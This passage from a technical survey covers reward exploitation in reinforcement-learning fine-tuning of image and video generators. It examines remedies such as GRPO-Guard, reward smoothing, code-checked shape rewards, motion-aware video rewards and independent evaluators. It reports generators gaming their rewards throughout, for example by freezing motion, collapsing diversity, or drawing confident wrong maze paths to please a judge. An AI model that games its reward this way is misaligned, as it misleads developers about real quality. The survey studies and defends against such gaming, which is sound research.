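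As a result, high-scoring images almost never reach the upper limit. Wang and colleagues counted clipping events in Flow-GRPO and found none at the upper limit at any denoising step, and many at the lower limit in the last step. The clip therefore limited the updates that discourage low-scoring images but not those that encourage high-scoring ones. If the reward overrates an image, the clip does not slow the generator's move towards it.

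GRPO-Guard removes the shift and rescales what remains:

log ρ̂ = n·(log ρ + s²/2)

where n is the size of the noise in that step. The corrected log ratios centre on zero, and their spread no longer depends directly on the noise schedule. The method also rebalances the denoising steps. In Flow-GRPO, the gradient was about 20 times larger at some steps than at others, which let a few low-noise steps dominate training. GRPO-Guard reduces that to about 2.5 times.

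Wang and colleagues measured quality with "gold" scores, which are learned scores other than the training reward (the proxy). For training on GenEval and rendered text, the gold score was PickScore. It fell sharply under the ordinary methods as the proxy score rose, but GRPO-Guard kept it higher at a similar proxy score. The gold scores in the table are instead the average of HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward, with the base model set to 1. DanceGRPO is another adaptation of GRPO to image generators.

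| Generator and method | Training reward | Proxy, ordinary | Proxy, GRPO-Guard | Gold, ordinary | Gold, GRPO-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 3.5 Medium, Flow-GRPO | GenEval | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| SD 3.5 Medium, Flow-GRPO | Rendered text | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| SD 3.5 Medium, Flow-GRPO | PickScore | 23.1 | 23.3 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| FLUX.1-dev, DanceGRPO | GenEval | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
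| FLUX.1-dev, DanceGRPO | Rendered text | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

GRPO-Guard nearly eliminated the loss in gold score on text rendering, but on GenEval with Stable Diffusion 3.5 the gold score still fell by 11%. The gold score can also miss visible defects. In the ordinary PickScore run, it rose by 16% even though the generated people had distorted proportions and almost the same face in every image. People who compared 100 pairs each for text rendering and GenEval clearly preferred GRPO-Guard's image quality.

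GRPO-Guard also used a lower learning rate and a different clip range, so its main comparison doesn't isolate the effect of correcting the ratios. A text-rendering test that added the corrections one at a time is more convincing. Recentring the ratios alone greatly reduced the fall in the gold score, and equalising their spread reduced it further.

The correction needs no additional model and can be combined with a KL penalty. Wang and colleagues tested this combination on text rendering with β = 0.04, and it learned faster and achieved a higher gold score than Flow-GRPO with the same penalty.

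Biased clipping can't fully explain exploitation, because DiffusionNFT has no probability ratios to clip and still exploited GenEval badly in He's experiments when trained without a penalty. Its GenEval score rose from 0.63 to 0.94, while its HPSv3 score fell from 9.70 to 5.66. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't remove exploitation caused by a faulty reward model.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation may also be at fault, since it gives near-ties as much weight as clear differences. He and colleagues dropped the division, which takes much less compute than the pairwise comparisons in Pref-GRPO. In the unpenalised GenEval run, the HPSv3 score ended at 6.91 instead of 6.73, a small gain that still left it far below the base model.

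### Smoothing the reward's gradient

Methods such as ReFL send the reward's gradient back through the generator, so they can raise the score through pixel changes that may have little to do with what a person sees. GRPO avoids this weakness because it does not use the reward's gradient. Adversarial attacks on image classifiers exploit gradients in a similar way, making almost invisible pixel changes that cause the classifier to give a wrong answer.

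Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, propose that a score is less trustworthy where it is *sharp*, meaning that a tiny change to the image lowers it a lot. They replace the reward with its lowest value among nearby images:

r_flat(x) = minimum of r(x + δ) over all changes δ no larger than a small radius

Suppose image A scores 0.30 and image B scores 0.34, but the lowest scores within that radius are 0.29 for A and 0.26 for B. The original reward ranks B higher, while the flattened reward ranks A higher. Searching every nearby image would take too long, so Kim and Sim take one small step in the direction that lowers the score fastest and calculate the reward there.

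One way to limit exploitation is to perturb both the generator's weights and its images when computing each update. The method shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the reward, generates an image with the shifted weights, and shifts that image in the same way. It then uses the resulting gradient to update the original weights. The reward model doesn't need retraining, but every training step requires extra gradient calculations.

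Kim and Sim tested the link between sharpness and exploitation by training Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 and measuring both during training. Sharpness had a correlation of −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward. This fits their explanation but does not establish it, because sharpness and exploitation could both increase with training time without one causing the other.

The results from training are better evidence. The table shows AlignProp, one of the backpropagation methods, on the HPSv2 test prompts.

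| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.032 |
| AlignProp with smoothing | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.528 |

Without smoothing, AlignProp raised the HPSv2.1 score but lowered PickScore below the base model's level. Smoothing reversed the drop in PickScore, but it also raised HPSv2.1 by 7 points, so the run without smoothing may simply have trained poorly. Smoothing produced much smaller gains with ReFL, a stronger method. On Stable Diffusion 3, it raised ReFL's PickScore on DrawBench from 22.38 to 22.51, compared with 22.45 for the base model. Kim and Sim regard their human comparison, which had 17 raters, as supporting evidence only.

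Smoothing should help most against fine noise and other small-scale patterns, like those in the over-detailed ReFL images that people disliked in Zhang's comparison. It helps much less against a broad bias. If a reward gives high scores to saturated colour, every slightly altered version of a saturated image will also score well, so the bias will remain after smoothing.

### Rewards that a program can check

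A more direct remedy is to give the generator a reward with fewer errors to exploit. The usual verifiable rewards still rely on a trained object detector or text reader. *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) removes the trained network from the reward by using scenes simple enough for ordinary code to check. The scenes contain circles, squares and triangles in eight colours on a plain background.

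1. A program creates a scene by choosing the shapes, colours, positions and sizes.
2. It lists the requirements that hold in the scene, drawing on a library of 46 types that cover counts, positions, sizes, contact and containment.
3. It selects some of these requirements and turns them into a prompt with fixed templates, for example "Place the purple circle below the yellow square".
4. It draws the original scene and confirms that the checking code accepts it. It then changes one requirement and confirms that the code rejects the same picture.

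Deriving the prompt from a finished scene guarantees that the prompt is possible. A program that combined requirements at random could ask for A inside B, B inside C and C inside A. A scene can satisfy any two of these requirements but not all three.

The generator never sees the original scene, and any image that meets the requirements earns full credit. To check an image, the code separates the pixels by colour, joins touching pixels of one colour into objects, and classifies each object's shape by its outline. A short function then tests each requirement. For "left of", it measures the horizontal distance d between the two groups' average positions, counted as positive when the first group is on the left, and compares it with a required margin m:

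partial credit = min(1, max(0, d/m))

If the margin is 24 pixels and the distance is 12, the image earns 0.5. Partial credit is useful early in training, when many groups would contain no passing image and pass-or-fail scoring would therefore provide no training signal for them.

Partial credit also creates an opening for exploitation. For a prompt that includes a spatial relation, the weighted sum of credits is

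0.55·objects + 0.15·relations + 0.15·no forbidden content + 0.10·no extra objects + 0.05·background

A reward computed entirely by code still needs safeguards against exploitation. If Li and colleagues used only a sum of component scores, a generator that drew the right objects but ignored where they should go would earn 0.85. They therefore multiply the sum by several penalty factors. One of these is 0.25 + 0.75·relations, which lowers that generator's reward to 0.85 × 0.25, or about 0.21.

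On 508 human judgements of generated images, a version of the checking code that the researchers had finalized in advance agreed with people 89.4% of the time. The released version agreed 94.7% of the time, but the researchers had adjusted it using those same judgements, so the lower figure is the safer estimate of the code's accuracy.

Li and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO on 100,000 relatively easy tasks. Their benchmark, VVRBench, counts an image as correct only if it meets every requirement.

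| Measure | Base model | After training on shapes |
|---|---|---|
| VVRBench accuracy | 2.8% | 28.3% |
| GenEval | 0.616 | 0.729 |
| Rendered text | 0.476 | 0.587 |
| ImageReward | 0.929 | 1.114 |
| HPSv3 | 7.69 | 8.28 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.300 | 0.294 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 5.52 | 5.48 |

Training on tasks as hard as the benchmark's raised VVRBench accuracy further, to 46.6%. Transfer to other prompts matters more to a developer, because few users request images of coloured triangles. Most of the GenEval gain came from positions and counting, the skills practised in the shape tasks. On 160 natural prompts, people preferred the trained generator to the base model 71.6% of the time (95% confidence interval 66% to 77%). These human preferences are stronger evidence than a rise in other learned scores, which might share the same errors.

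After training on the shape tasks, the generator drew a vase in one DrawBench image as a flat shape without shading, so the look of the training scenes may have carried over. The slightly lower HPSv2.1 and aesthetic scores are consistent with this. Shading returned when training mixed the shape tasks with prompts from GenEval2, a benchmark of real objects scored by a vision-language model. People preferred images from this mixture to those from training on GenEval2 alone 58.6% of the time. Adding shape tasks to a mixture of five existing rewards improved eight of ten other measures, but the text-rendering score fell from 0.856 to 0.826 because each original reward then had a smaller share of the prompts.

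Program-checked rewards work best as one part of a mixture because much of what people want has no exact definition. Fixed rules can't determine whether a hand looks natural from an unusual angle, whether a picture is beautiful, or whether it captures the mood of "a tired nurse after a night shift". Code can measure sharpness or saturation, but the right amount depends on the prompt. Judging these properties still requires people or a learned model.

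### Retraining the reward against reference images

The reward model can also change during training. Mao and colleagues start with PickScore as the reward model and a set of high-quality reference images made with another generator, Qwen-Image. When the trained generator's images outscore the references on average, the researchers treat this as a sign of exploitation and retrain the last layers of PickScore to rate the references higher. The generator and the reward model then continue to adapt to each other.

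This method achieved nearly the same PickScore as ordinary Flow-GRPO, 22.78 compared with 22.82, and human experts preferred its image quality 70.0% of the time. But training on PickScore still tended to make image quality worse than the base model's. Mao and colleagues had more success with a new reward that uses DINO features and learns to distinguish reference images from generated ones. Experts preferred the resulting generator to the base model for aesthetics 72.4% of the time.

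The approach replaces one proxy with another, because the generator learns to resemble the reference images, including any faults and habits of style they contain. A rule such as a text score cannot be retrained in this way, so Mao and colleagues combined it with a measure of similarity to the references.

### Matching the remedy to the symptom

A developer should first check how the reward ranks the base model's images. If it misranks them on the intended property, a KL penalty or a better optimiser will only slow the damage. If the ranking is sound at first and fails later, the training controls are worth trying, starting with those that need the least compute.

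It is best to compare remedies at the same proxy score as well as after the same number of steps. A method that merely slows training will look safer at step 1,000 because the generator has had less opportunity to exploit the reward. Changing one control at a time makes it easier to identify which one caused a difference.

| Symptom | Likely cause | First remedy to try | What it leaves unfixed |
|---|---|---|---|
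| Independent scores rise and then fall | Too much optimisation | Return to the best checkpoint, then add or strengthen the KL penalty | Biases among images the base model often makes |
| Different starting noise gives nearly the same image | Collapse onto a few high-scoring images | KL penalty, or GARDO's diversity term | Faults that all the varied images share |
| The penalty works, but training is too slow | Penalty on images that do not need it | GARDO's selective penalty and moving reference | Faults that the auxiliary rewards also miss |
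| Clipping affects bad images but never good ones | Probability ratios mostly below 1 | GRPO-Guard's corrected ratios | Errors in the reward itself |
| Near-ties influence training as much as clear differences | Division by the group's standard deviation | Drop the division, or use pairwise win rates as in Pref-GRPO | A consistent bias in the judge |
| Fine noise or excess texture appears when training uses the reward's gradient | Sharp reward | Smooth the gradient | Broad preferences, such as for vivid colour |
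| Wrong counts or positions | Reward barely measures them | Mix in program-checked tasks | Looks, mood and realism |
| Warped or duplicated parts | Reward gives no signal about structure | Add a dedicated check such as ArtifactReward, or a gate that withholds reward from flawed images | Faults that the new check cannot detect |
| Generated images outscore clearly better reference images | Reward no longer valid on the new images | Retrain the reward with fresh human comparisons or reference images | Biases in the new ratings or references |

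## Reward models for video

A video reward has to judge everything an image reward does, and also what happens between frames. For example, a person should move as the prompt asks, keep the same face and clothes, and fall after stepping off a ledge. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Video Generation Models* that small errors in single frames can build up into faults that a short clip doesn't reveal, and that stability and expressive movement can conflict. A generator can exploit that conflict by producing less movement, because a nearly still clip has few chances to flicker, distort a limb or break a law of physics.

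### What a reward misses between frames

Video is expensive to generate and to judge. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026) estimated that training Wan2.1-1.3B, a small open video generator, with Flow-GRPO takes 13.5 GPU-hours per iteration of 256 clips. Developers save money by training on short, low-resolution clips and by giving the reward model only some of the frames. In *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model called VideoReward on 182,000 comparisons. It receives two frames per second, or about 10 of the 81 frames in a five-second clip.

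A hand that waves exactly twice a second is in the same position in all 10 sampled frames, so it appears not to move. A flicker that lasts one frame of the video usually falls between the samples.

Some developers apply an image reward to separate frames, which gives it no information about their order. *Reward-Forcing* (2026) reports that applying ImageReward to randomly chosen frames lowered a measure of motion by more than 10 percentage points. Image rewards also predict people's choices less well on longer clips. *VisionReward* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that PickScore, an image reward, agreed with people on 75.4% of pairs of two-second clips, compared with 74.4% for the paper's own video reward, also called VisionReward. On six-second clips, PickScore agreed with people on 61.6% of pairs and VisionReward on 72.1%. VisionReward may have led partly because its training clips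 came from the same three generators as the six-second test clips.

Developers often add a score for consistency over time, such as the average similarity between each frame and the next. A frozen clip gets a perfect score, so no moving clip can beat it.

### Slowed and frozen clips as a test

*Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested rewards on 120 clips that generators had edited following instructions. Each clip had three altered versions of the same length as the original. "Hold-2" shows every second frame twice, "hold-4" shows every fourth frame four times, and the frozen version repeats the first frame. A separate test slowed the motion to a fifth of its speed. The composite reward in the table combines faithfulness to the instruction, preservation of the source and consistency over time.

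| Reward | An altered version scores highest of the four | Original beats hold-2 | Original beats frozen | Original beats slow motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite | 97% | 6% | 1% | 34% |
| VideoReward, motion-quality score | 98% | 11% | 7% | 11% |
| VideoReward, overall | 76% | 35% | 43% | 40% |
| VideoScore, an earlier video reward | 80% | 58% | 50% | 74% |
| Li, Gao and colleagues' own reward | 0% | 100% | 100% | 95% |

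Three of the four versions are altered, so random choice would select an altered one 75% of the time. The overall scores of VideoReward and VideoScore are therefore close to chance in the first column. The composite and VideoReward's motion-quality score are much worse than chance because they are consistently higher for versions with less motion.

In 500 votes from 25 raters, people had no such difficulty, choosing the original over hold-2 96% of the time and over hold-4 98% of the time. The held clips are easy to reject because they stutter as well as having fewer distinct frames, so slow motion is the cleaner test of whether a reward undervalues movement.

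Claude Opus 4.8, a general vision-language judge, penalized only the extreme case, frozen clips. On a scale from 1 to 7, it gave them an average of 3.71, compared with 5.38 for hold-2 clips and 5.29 for the originals.

### Motion lost during training

Evidence that training exploits this weakness comes from several groups that measured motion before and after training. The most common measure is the VBench benchmark's dynamic degree, the percentage of clips with more than a set amount of movement. It relies on optical flow, an estimate of how far each part of the picture shifts between frames.

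*CoRe* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured it while training against a latent reward, which saves computation by scoring the generator's compressed representation of a clip without decoding it into pixels.

| Generator | Training reward | Motion before and after | Other scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.1-1.3B (Choi and colleagues) | VideoReward | Dynamic degree 54.2 → 2.8 | VBench total 76.0 → 71.0 |
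| Wan2.1-1.3B (Choi and colleagues) | VideoReward's text and motion scores, with HPSv3 for visual quality | Dynamic degree 54.2 → 5.6 | VBench total 76.0 → 80.4 |
| Wan2.1-1.3B (Su, Han and colleagues) | Fixed latent reward | Dynamic degree 68.1 → 27.8 | Training reward 0.636 → 0.742 |
| UniVideo editor (Li, Gao and colleagues) | Composite | Down 61% | Text match up 0.05 |
| CogVideoX-2b (Li, Gao and colleagues) | VideoScore's consistency score | Down 42% | Text match up 0.01 |
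| CogVideoX-2b (Li, Gao and colleagues) | Composite | Up 19% | Text match up 0.02 |

The second row is the most worrying for a developer who watches a benchmark total, because the total rose by more than 4 points while nearly every clip became static.

The last row shows that the same reward can reduce motion in one generator and increase it in another. Li, Gao and colleagues also found no comparable loss with best-of-n selection among ordinary outputs. Their training samples were small. The 61% fall applies to clips that had real motion to begin with, and the significance test implies there were only six. Across all clips, motion fell by 28%.

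The decline can also be sudden. In one of Su, Han and colleagues' runs, which updated the reward but lacked some of their safeguards, dynamic degree fell from 83.7 at step 350 to 16.7 at step 450. They limit the problem by retraining the reward's scoring layers on the generator's latest clips, 10 times for every generator update, and by keeping the generator close to preferred real videos. After 600 steps, dynamic degree was 86.7, up from the base model's 68.1, but image quality had fallen from 67.9 to 64.4.

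A direct remedy is to reward movement. When Choi and colleagues added a reward based on optical flow, dynamic degree rose to 75.0 and the VBench total to 84.1. The rise in dynamic degree is weak evidence of better motion, because the training reward and the benchmark both rely on optical flow. The total is only 1 point above the base model's score with its usual classifier-free guidance. *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) also rewards motion, using a vision-language model to score the amount of motion as one of six separate rewards.

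A video generator can exploit a reward for movement by shaking the picture. Li, Gao and colleagues gave their reward model the differences between neighbouring frames as input and trained it to score slowed clips and randomly jittered clips below the originals. When trained without the jittered examples, the model ranked the original above a jittered copy only 53% of the time, compared with 100% when trained with them. Training generators with the full reward increased motion by only 1% for UniVideo and 9% for CogVideoX-2b.

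There is less evidence that video generators exploit reward models through implausible movement. *Wan-R1* (2026) describes a generator that learned to score well with a vision-language judge by producing maze videos in which the agent moved confidently along a wrong path. This example does not establish how often such failures happen.

### One overall score or several

In this made-up example, a developer trains a generator on prompts such as "a jogger runs through a park". Each score is out of 10.

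| Property | Weight | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness | 0.5 | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Motion | 0.2 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| Match with the text | 0.3 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Overall | | 6.3 | 6.5 |

The overall score rises although the jogger now barely moves. With these weights, 1 extra point of sharpness makes up for a loss of 2.5 points of motion. With equal weights, the overall score would have fallen from 6.3 to 5.7. A reward model trained on overall preferences makes similar trade-offs, but the developer can't see how much weight it gives each quality.

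VisionReward makes the weights visible. A vision-language model answers 64 yes/no questions about a clip, grouped into nine dimensions, and the reward is

R = sum of wᵢ over all questions answered "yes"

Xu, Huang and colleagues fitted VisionReward's weights wᵢ to people's choices within 1,795 pairs of clips, then used the overall reward to choose DPO training pairs for CogVideoX-5B. The overall score rose from 4.303 to 4.515, but the score for dynamic content fell from 0.053 to 0.034. When they kept only pairs in which one clip scored at least as high as the other on every dimension, the overall score reached 4.573 and the dynamic score fell less, to 0.042. VisionReward produced all these scores, so they show how it trades one property for another but are not independent evidence of quality.

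VideoReward gives separate scores for visual quality, motion quality and text alignment. To keep the prompt from influencing the visual and motion scores, the model computes them at a point in the input before the prompt appears. The accompanying test set, VideoGen-RewardBench, contains 26,500 pairs of videos from recent generators, with separate human labels for each of the three properties and for overall quality.

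| Reward (accuracy without ties, %) | Overall | Visual quality | Motion quality | Text alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoScore | 50.2 | 47.7 | 51.1 | 50.3 |
| VisionReward | 67.6 | 59.0 | 61.0 | 61.2 |
| VideoReward | 73.6 | 75.7 | 74.7 | 72.2 |

VideoScore does no better than guessing on video from newer generators, although it scored 71.7% on two-second clips from older ones.

Many motion labels are ties, so they contain little information. When ties count, a random scorer with the best possible cut-off for declaring a tie gets 59.1% accuracy on motion quality, compared with 66.0% for VideoReward. The random scorer probably gets this score by calling every pair a tie, which would mean that people saw no difference in motion in about 59% of pairs.

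Separate scores can show that training improved some qualities of the videos but worsened others. In one of Liu and colleagues' DPO runs, the trained generator beat the base model on visual quality for 88% of prompts and on motion quality for 91%, but on text alignment for only 28%. The average of the three is 69%, which on its own would have suggested that training had succeeded.

Separate reward scores for video help only if each one measures what its name suggests. VideoReward's motion-quality score matched human judgments on 74.7% of ordinary pairs, but in a test with altered clips it ranked frozen versions above the originals 93% of the time. Developers need to measure separately whether motion is smooth and undistorted and whether there is enough of it.

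### SoliReward: pass-or-fail labels

*SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) tries to reduce labelling errors by having annotators judge one clip at a time instead of comparing clips. They mark each clip as a pass or a fail for deformed subjects, physical plausibility or match with the prompt. These labels were more consistent than comparisons but still noisy. When five annotators labelled a subset both ways, their agreement beyond chance (Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect) was 0.49 for pass-or-fail labels and 0.35 for comparisons.

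The researchers labelled 250,000 clips from in-house generators and turned the labels into training pairs. Any passing clip can be paired with any failing clip, even from a different prompt, so a prompt with only one clip is still useful. This gave almost the same accuracy as pairing clips from the same prompt. But if calm scenes pass more often than scenes with fast action, the reward model may learn to favour calm scenes. A developer who trains with GRPO should therefore also measure within-prompt accuracy.

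SoliReward adds pairs of two passing clips, which it treats as ties. For a score difference Δ, the loss on a tie is

−½·log sigmoid(Δ) − ½·log sigmoid(−Δ)

The loss for a tied pair of passing clips is 0.69 when their scores are equal and 1.13 when they differ by 2, so training pulls the scores together. This is meant to keep any one clip from getting an unusually high score, which would lead GRPO to reinforce that clip strongly. Two failing clips never count as a tie, because one may be much worse than the other. Lian and colleagues recommend ties only for criteria where two passing clips are practically equal, such as whether a person has an extra arm, and not for criteria such as beauty.

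The reward model was tested on held-out clips from the in-house generators and on clips from four generators absent from its training data (Wan2.1, Wan2.2, Veo 3 and Seedance 1.0).

| Reward (accuracy, %) | Physics and deformation, held-out | Physics and deformation, new generators | Text, held-out | Text, new generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoScore | 62.30 | 67.09 | 52.75 | 54.05 |
| VideoPhy | 67.35 | 65.10 | 54.85 | 60.52 |
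| VideoReward | 54.40 | 71.60 | 49.50 | 49.14 |
| SoliReward | 78.48 | 80.08 | 79.02 | 60.25 |

SoliReward's accuracy on physics rose from 78.48% to 80.08% on the test set of videos from new generators. VideoReward gained 17 points between the same two sets, which suggests that this set is easier, so the rise doesn't show that SoliReward works better on unfamiliar video. On text alignment, SoliReward's accuracy fell by 19 points.

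### Does accuracy on unfamiliar video predict training results?

Lian and colleagues argue that accuracy on unfamiliar video predicts a reward model's usefulness in training better than accuracy on held-out video does. This is plausible, because training moves the generator's output away from the clips the reward model learned from. But they support the claim mainly with a citation, and their own experiments don't test it directly.

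Their results show that small differences in reward accuracy are a poor guide to the trained generator's human fidelity, a VBench-2.0 score for anatomy, clothing and identity. They trained HunyuanVideo, an open video generator, with several versions of the reward. The version without ties had 77.63% accuracy and led to a fidelity score of 0.869, while the version with ties had 78.27% accuracy and led to 0.900. Adding a loss that trains the reward as a pass-or-fail classifier left accuracy almost unchanged, at 78.32%, but lowered fidelity to 0.883. These appear to be held-out accuracies, so the comparison doesn't test whether accuracy on new generators would have been a better guide.

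Two of the paper's simpler designs could be used to test directly whether accuracy on held-out pairs or on new generators better predicts how useful a reward model is for training. One design reads the score from a special token, and the other uses the probability of "Yes". The special-token design is slightly more accurate on held-out physics pairs (75.9% against 75.4%) but less accurate on new generators (73.6% against 78.5%). If accuracy on new generators is the better predictor, training with the "Yes" design should produce the better generator. The published training results include the "Yes" design but not the special-token design.

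Even that test would be limited, because video from a different generator is unfamiliar to the reward model in a different way from video that training has pushed towards the reward model's errors. The reward model's accuracy on video from checkpoints of a short training run is closer to what the developer needs to know.

Training HunyuanVideo with SoliReward raised its human fidelity score from 0.843 to 0.900, compared with 0.870 when the reward was VideoReward's motion-quality score. Human fidelity could rise as motion falls, because a person who barely moves can still have correct anatomy, unchanging clothes and a stable face. The training results therefore also need a check on how much people move.

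### Summed rewards and saturation

Adding several rewards together does not remove the problem. *Rethinking Reward Signals in Video GRPO* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways a sum can fail.

A generator may raise one reward at the expense of another. For example, flicker and camera shake can raise a motion score while making the picture worse, though the evidence for this is a set of example frames. Measurements show a milder trade-off. Training Wan2.1-1.3B on three rewards with DanceGRPO raised VideoReward's motion score from 0.291 to 0.302 and its text score from −1.91 to −1.17, but lowered its visual score from 3.448 to 3.412.

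Rewards can also *saturate*, meaning that the clips in a group end up with nearly the same score. GRPO then amplifies score differences that may be mostly noise. Li, Liang and colleagues plotted this loss of spread over training and found that a larger judge delayed it but did not prevent it.

Their remedy, TaRoS, recalculates the weight of each reward for every group of clips. The weight of reward j is proportional to exp(gⱼ), where

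gⱼ = h(average score − τⱼ) + β·(Sⱼ − Sⱼ₊₁)

Here h is a smooth increasing function such as a sigmoid, τⱼ is a threshold and β sets the strength of the second term. Sⱼ measures how unevenly reward j is distributed within the group, from 0 when all the clips score the same to 1 when one clip has the whole score. Sⱼ₊₁ is the same measure for the next reward in a fixed order that starts with visual quality. A reward that no longer separates the clips should therefore lose weight.

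A small calculation suggests the effect can be slight. Suppose four clips have visual scores of 0.90, 0.91, 0.92 and 0.93, and motion scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. S is almost 0 for visual quality and 0.17 for motion. With a plain sigmoid, thresholds of 0.75 and β = 0.3, both rewards get a weight of about 50%, because the high average visual score cancels the penalty for saturation. A steeper function would move the weights further apart. If the rewards are simply added, the saturated one has little influence on the ranking anyway, since its scores barely differ. Saturation does more harm when every reward has saturated, or when the developer normalises each reward separately before adding them.

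| Generator and judge (VBench total) | Base model | DanceGRPO | TaRoS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.1-1.3B, VideoReward | 79.58 | 79.46 | 79.84 |
| Wan2.1-1.3B, Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 79.58 | 79.72 | 80.56 |
| Wan2.1-14B, VideoReward | 81.46 | – | 81.58 |
| Wan2.1-14B, Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 81.46 | – | 82.09 |

TaRoS's gains are small with VideoReward and somewhat larger with the 72-billion-parameter judge. In the three-reward experiment, it raised all three scores, including visual quality. On HunyuanVideo, it raised the score for several objects in one scene from 69.5 to 71.4, background consistency from 96.5 to 96.9 and freedom from flicker from 99.1 to 99.4. Background consistency and freedom from flicker also tend to rise when a clip has less motion. For Wan2.1-1.3B, Choi and colleagues report a dynamic degree of 58.3 both for TaRoS with the larger judge and for DanceGRPO with VideoReward, so there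 is no sign that the new weights added movement.

Li, Liang and colleagues also asked 65 people to compare TaRoS with the base Wan generator. For motion quality, 48% of answers favoured TaRoS and 19% favoured the base model. This is evidence that the training as a whole helps, but isolating the effect of the weights would require a comparison with DanceGRPO.

### Checks for a video generator

The general warning signs for images still apply to video, but a developer should also measure motion at every checkpoint. The simplest way is to generate clips from the checkpoint and the base model with the same prompts and starting noise, then compare their optical flow. The share of nearly still clips is more informative than the average flow, which a few shaky clips can raise. Counting nearly identical neighbouring frames helps catch stutter. Separating camera movement from the subject's movement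 also helps, because a slow pan across a motionless runner produces plenty of optical flow. Checkpoints should be close together, because motion can collapse within 100 training steps.

Before training, the developer can use the reward model to score the base model's clips alongside frozen, slowed and jittered copies of them. A clip with good motion should score higher than all of its altered copies. If the reward model samples frames, the test should include faults shorter than the gap between sampled frames.

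The test prompts should include large movements with a visible result, such as "a gymnast cartwheels from the left edge of the mat to the right" or "a dog jumps over a fence and lands on the other side". A rater can then check facts, such as whether the dog got over the fence. Other prompts should call for stillness, such as "a candle burning in a windless room", to detect a generator that has learned to add movement everywhere. Prompts with falling objects, collisions and pouring water test physical plausibility.

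Raters should watch each whole clip at normal speed, because still frames hide stutter and an excerpt can miss a face that changes in the last second. They can then replay it to look for brief faults. *A Systematic Post-Train Framework for Video Generation* (2026) uses a three-way comparison (good, same or bad), so raters don't have to invent a preference when two clips are about equal. It collects one overall verdict. Separate questions about picture quality, the amount and quality of movement, and the match with the prompt would show whether a sharper picture came with less or worse motion.

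## Evaluating the trained generator independently

Training produces several checkpoints and a higher proxy reward. To show that the generator itself improved, the developer needs an evaluator whose errors differ from the reward model's, because training will already have exploited any errors they share.

### What makes an evaluator independent

Four conditions make shared errors less likely:

- The evaluator learned from different human ratings, or from none.
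- It starts from a different network.
- The test prompts played no part in training.
- The evaluator played no part in training or in choosing the checkpoint.

Metrics with different names often fail the first two conditions.

| Evaluator | Starting network | Human ratings | Overlaps with |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic predictor | CLIP | Ratings of single images | PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIPScore, through CLIP |
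| PickScore | CLIP | Pick-a-Pic | The other CLIP scores; HPSv3, through its data |
| HPSv2 | CLIP | HPDv2 | The other CLIP scores; HPSv3, through its data |
| ImageReward | BLIP | ImageReward comparisons | BLIP question-answering scores; HPSv3, through its data |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL | New ratings plus pairs from all three datasets above | PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward |
| GenEval | Object detector, with CLIP for colours | None | Detector rewards; CLIP scores, on colour |

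HPSv2, PickScore and the aesthetic predictor all use CLIP, so the last two are not fully independent checks on a generator trained with HPSv2. Diversity measures can also overlap with the reward. *Adaptive Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization for Fine-tuning Generative Models* (2025) uses CLIPScore as the reward and measures diversity as the average distance between CLIP encodings, although it also adds a BLIP-based score to offset the biases of a single architecture.

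*Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (Gourabathina, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2026) steers generation with ImageReward and describes its benchmark evaluators as independent. But one of them uses a BLIP model to check whether colours, shapes and textures belong to the right objects, and ImageReward also starts from BLIP. The score from this evaluator rose from 39.6 to 59.3 on Stable Diffusion 1.4. At least part of the gain is probably real, because scores from evaluators that don't use BLIP also rose. GPT-4o's rating on rare combinations of objects rose from 37.0 to 57.6, and GenEval's counting score rose from 35.0 to 61.3.

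The evaluator can also overlap with the models that prepare the training data. Ban and colleagues used Gemini models to write the checklist questions for training and another Gemini model as their main judge.

Developers can measure how often two evaluators are wrong together by testing both on pairs that people have judged. If each is right on 70% of pairs and they err independently, both will be wrong on 9% (0.3 × 0.3). If both are wrong on 25%, the second evaluator adds little. A rate somewhat above 9% is normal because some pairs are hard for every evaluator, so the shared error rate is most useful for choosing between candidate evaluators.

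Other reward models take little enough compute to run at every checkpoint. A drop in one of their scores is a useful warning, but a rise is weak evidence of improvement, since Hong and colleagues found that existing reward models share a weakness in detecting structural faults.

### How far vision-language judges agree with people

*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on images from recent generators. The text-to-image part has 1,000 pairs, and three professional annotators compared each pair without knowing which generator made which image.

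| Evaluator (agreement with people, %) | All pairs | Both images from one generator | Different generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4 | 70.4 | 79.7 |
| GPT-5 | 70.5 | 66.8 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5 | 68.4 | 73.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1 | 59.1 | 71.0 |
| GPT-4o | 60.3 | – | – |
| HPSv3 | 60.2 | – | – |
| PickScore | 58.6 | – | – |
| HPSv2 | 54.7 | – | – |
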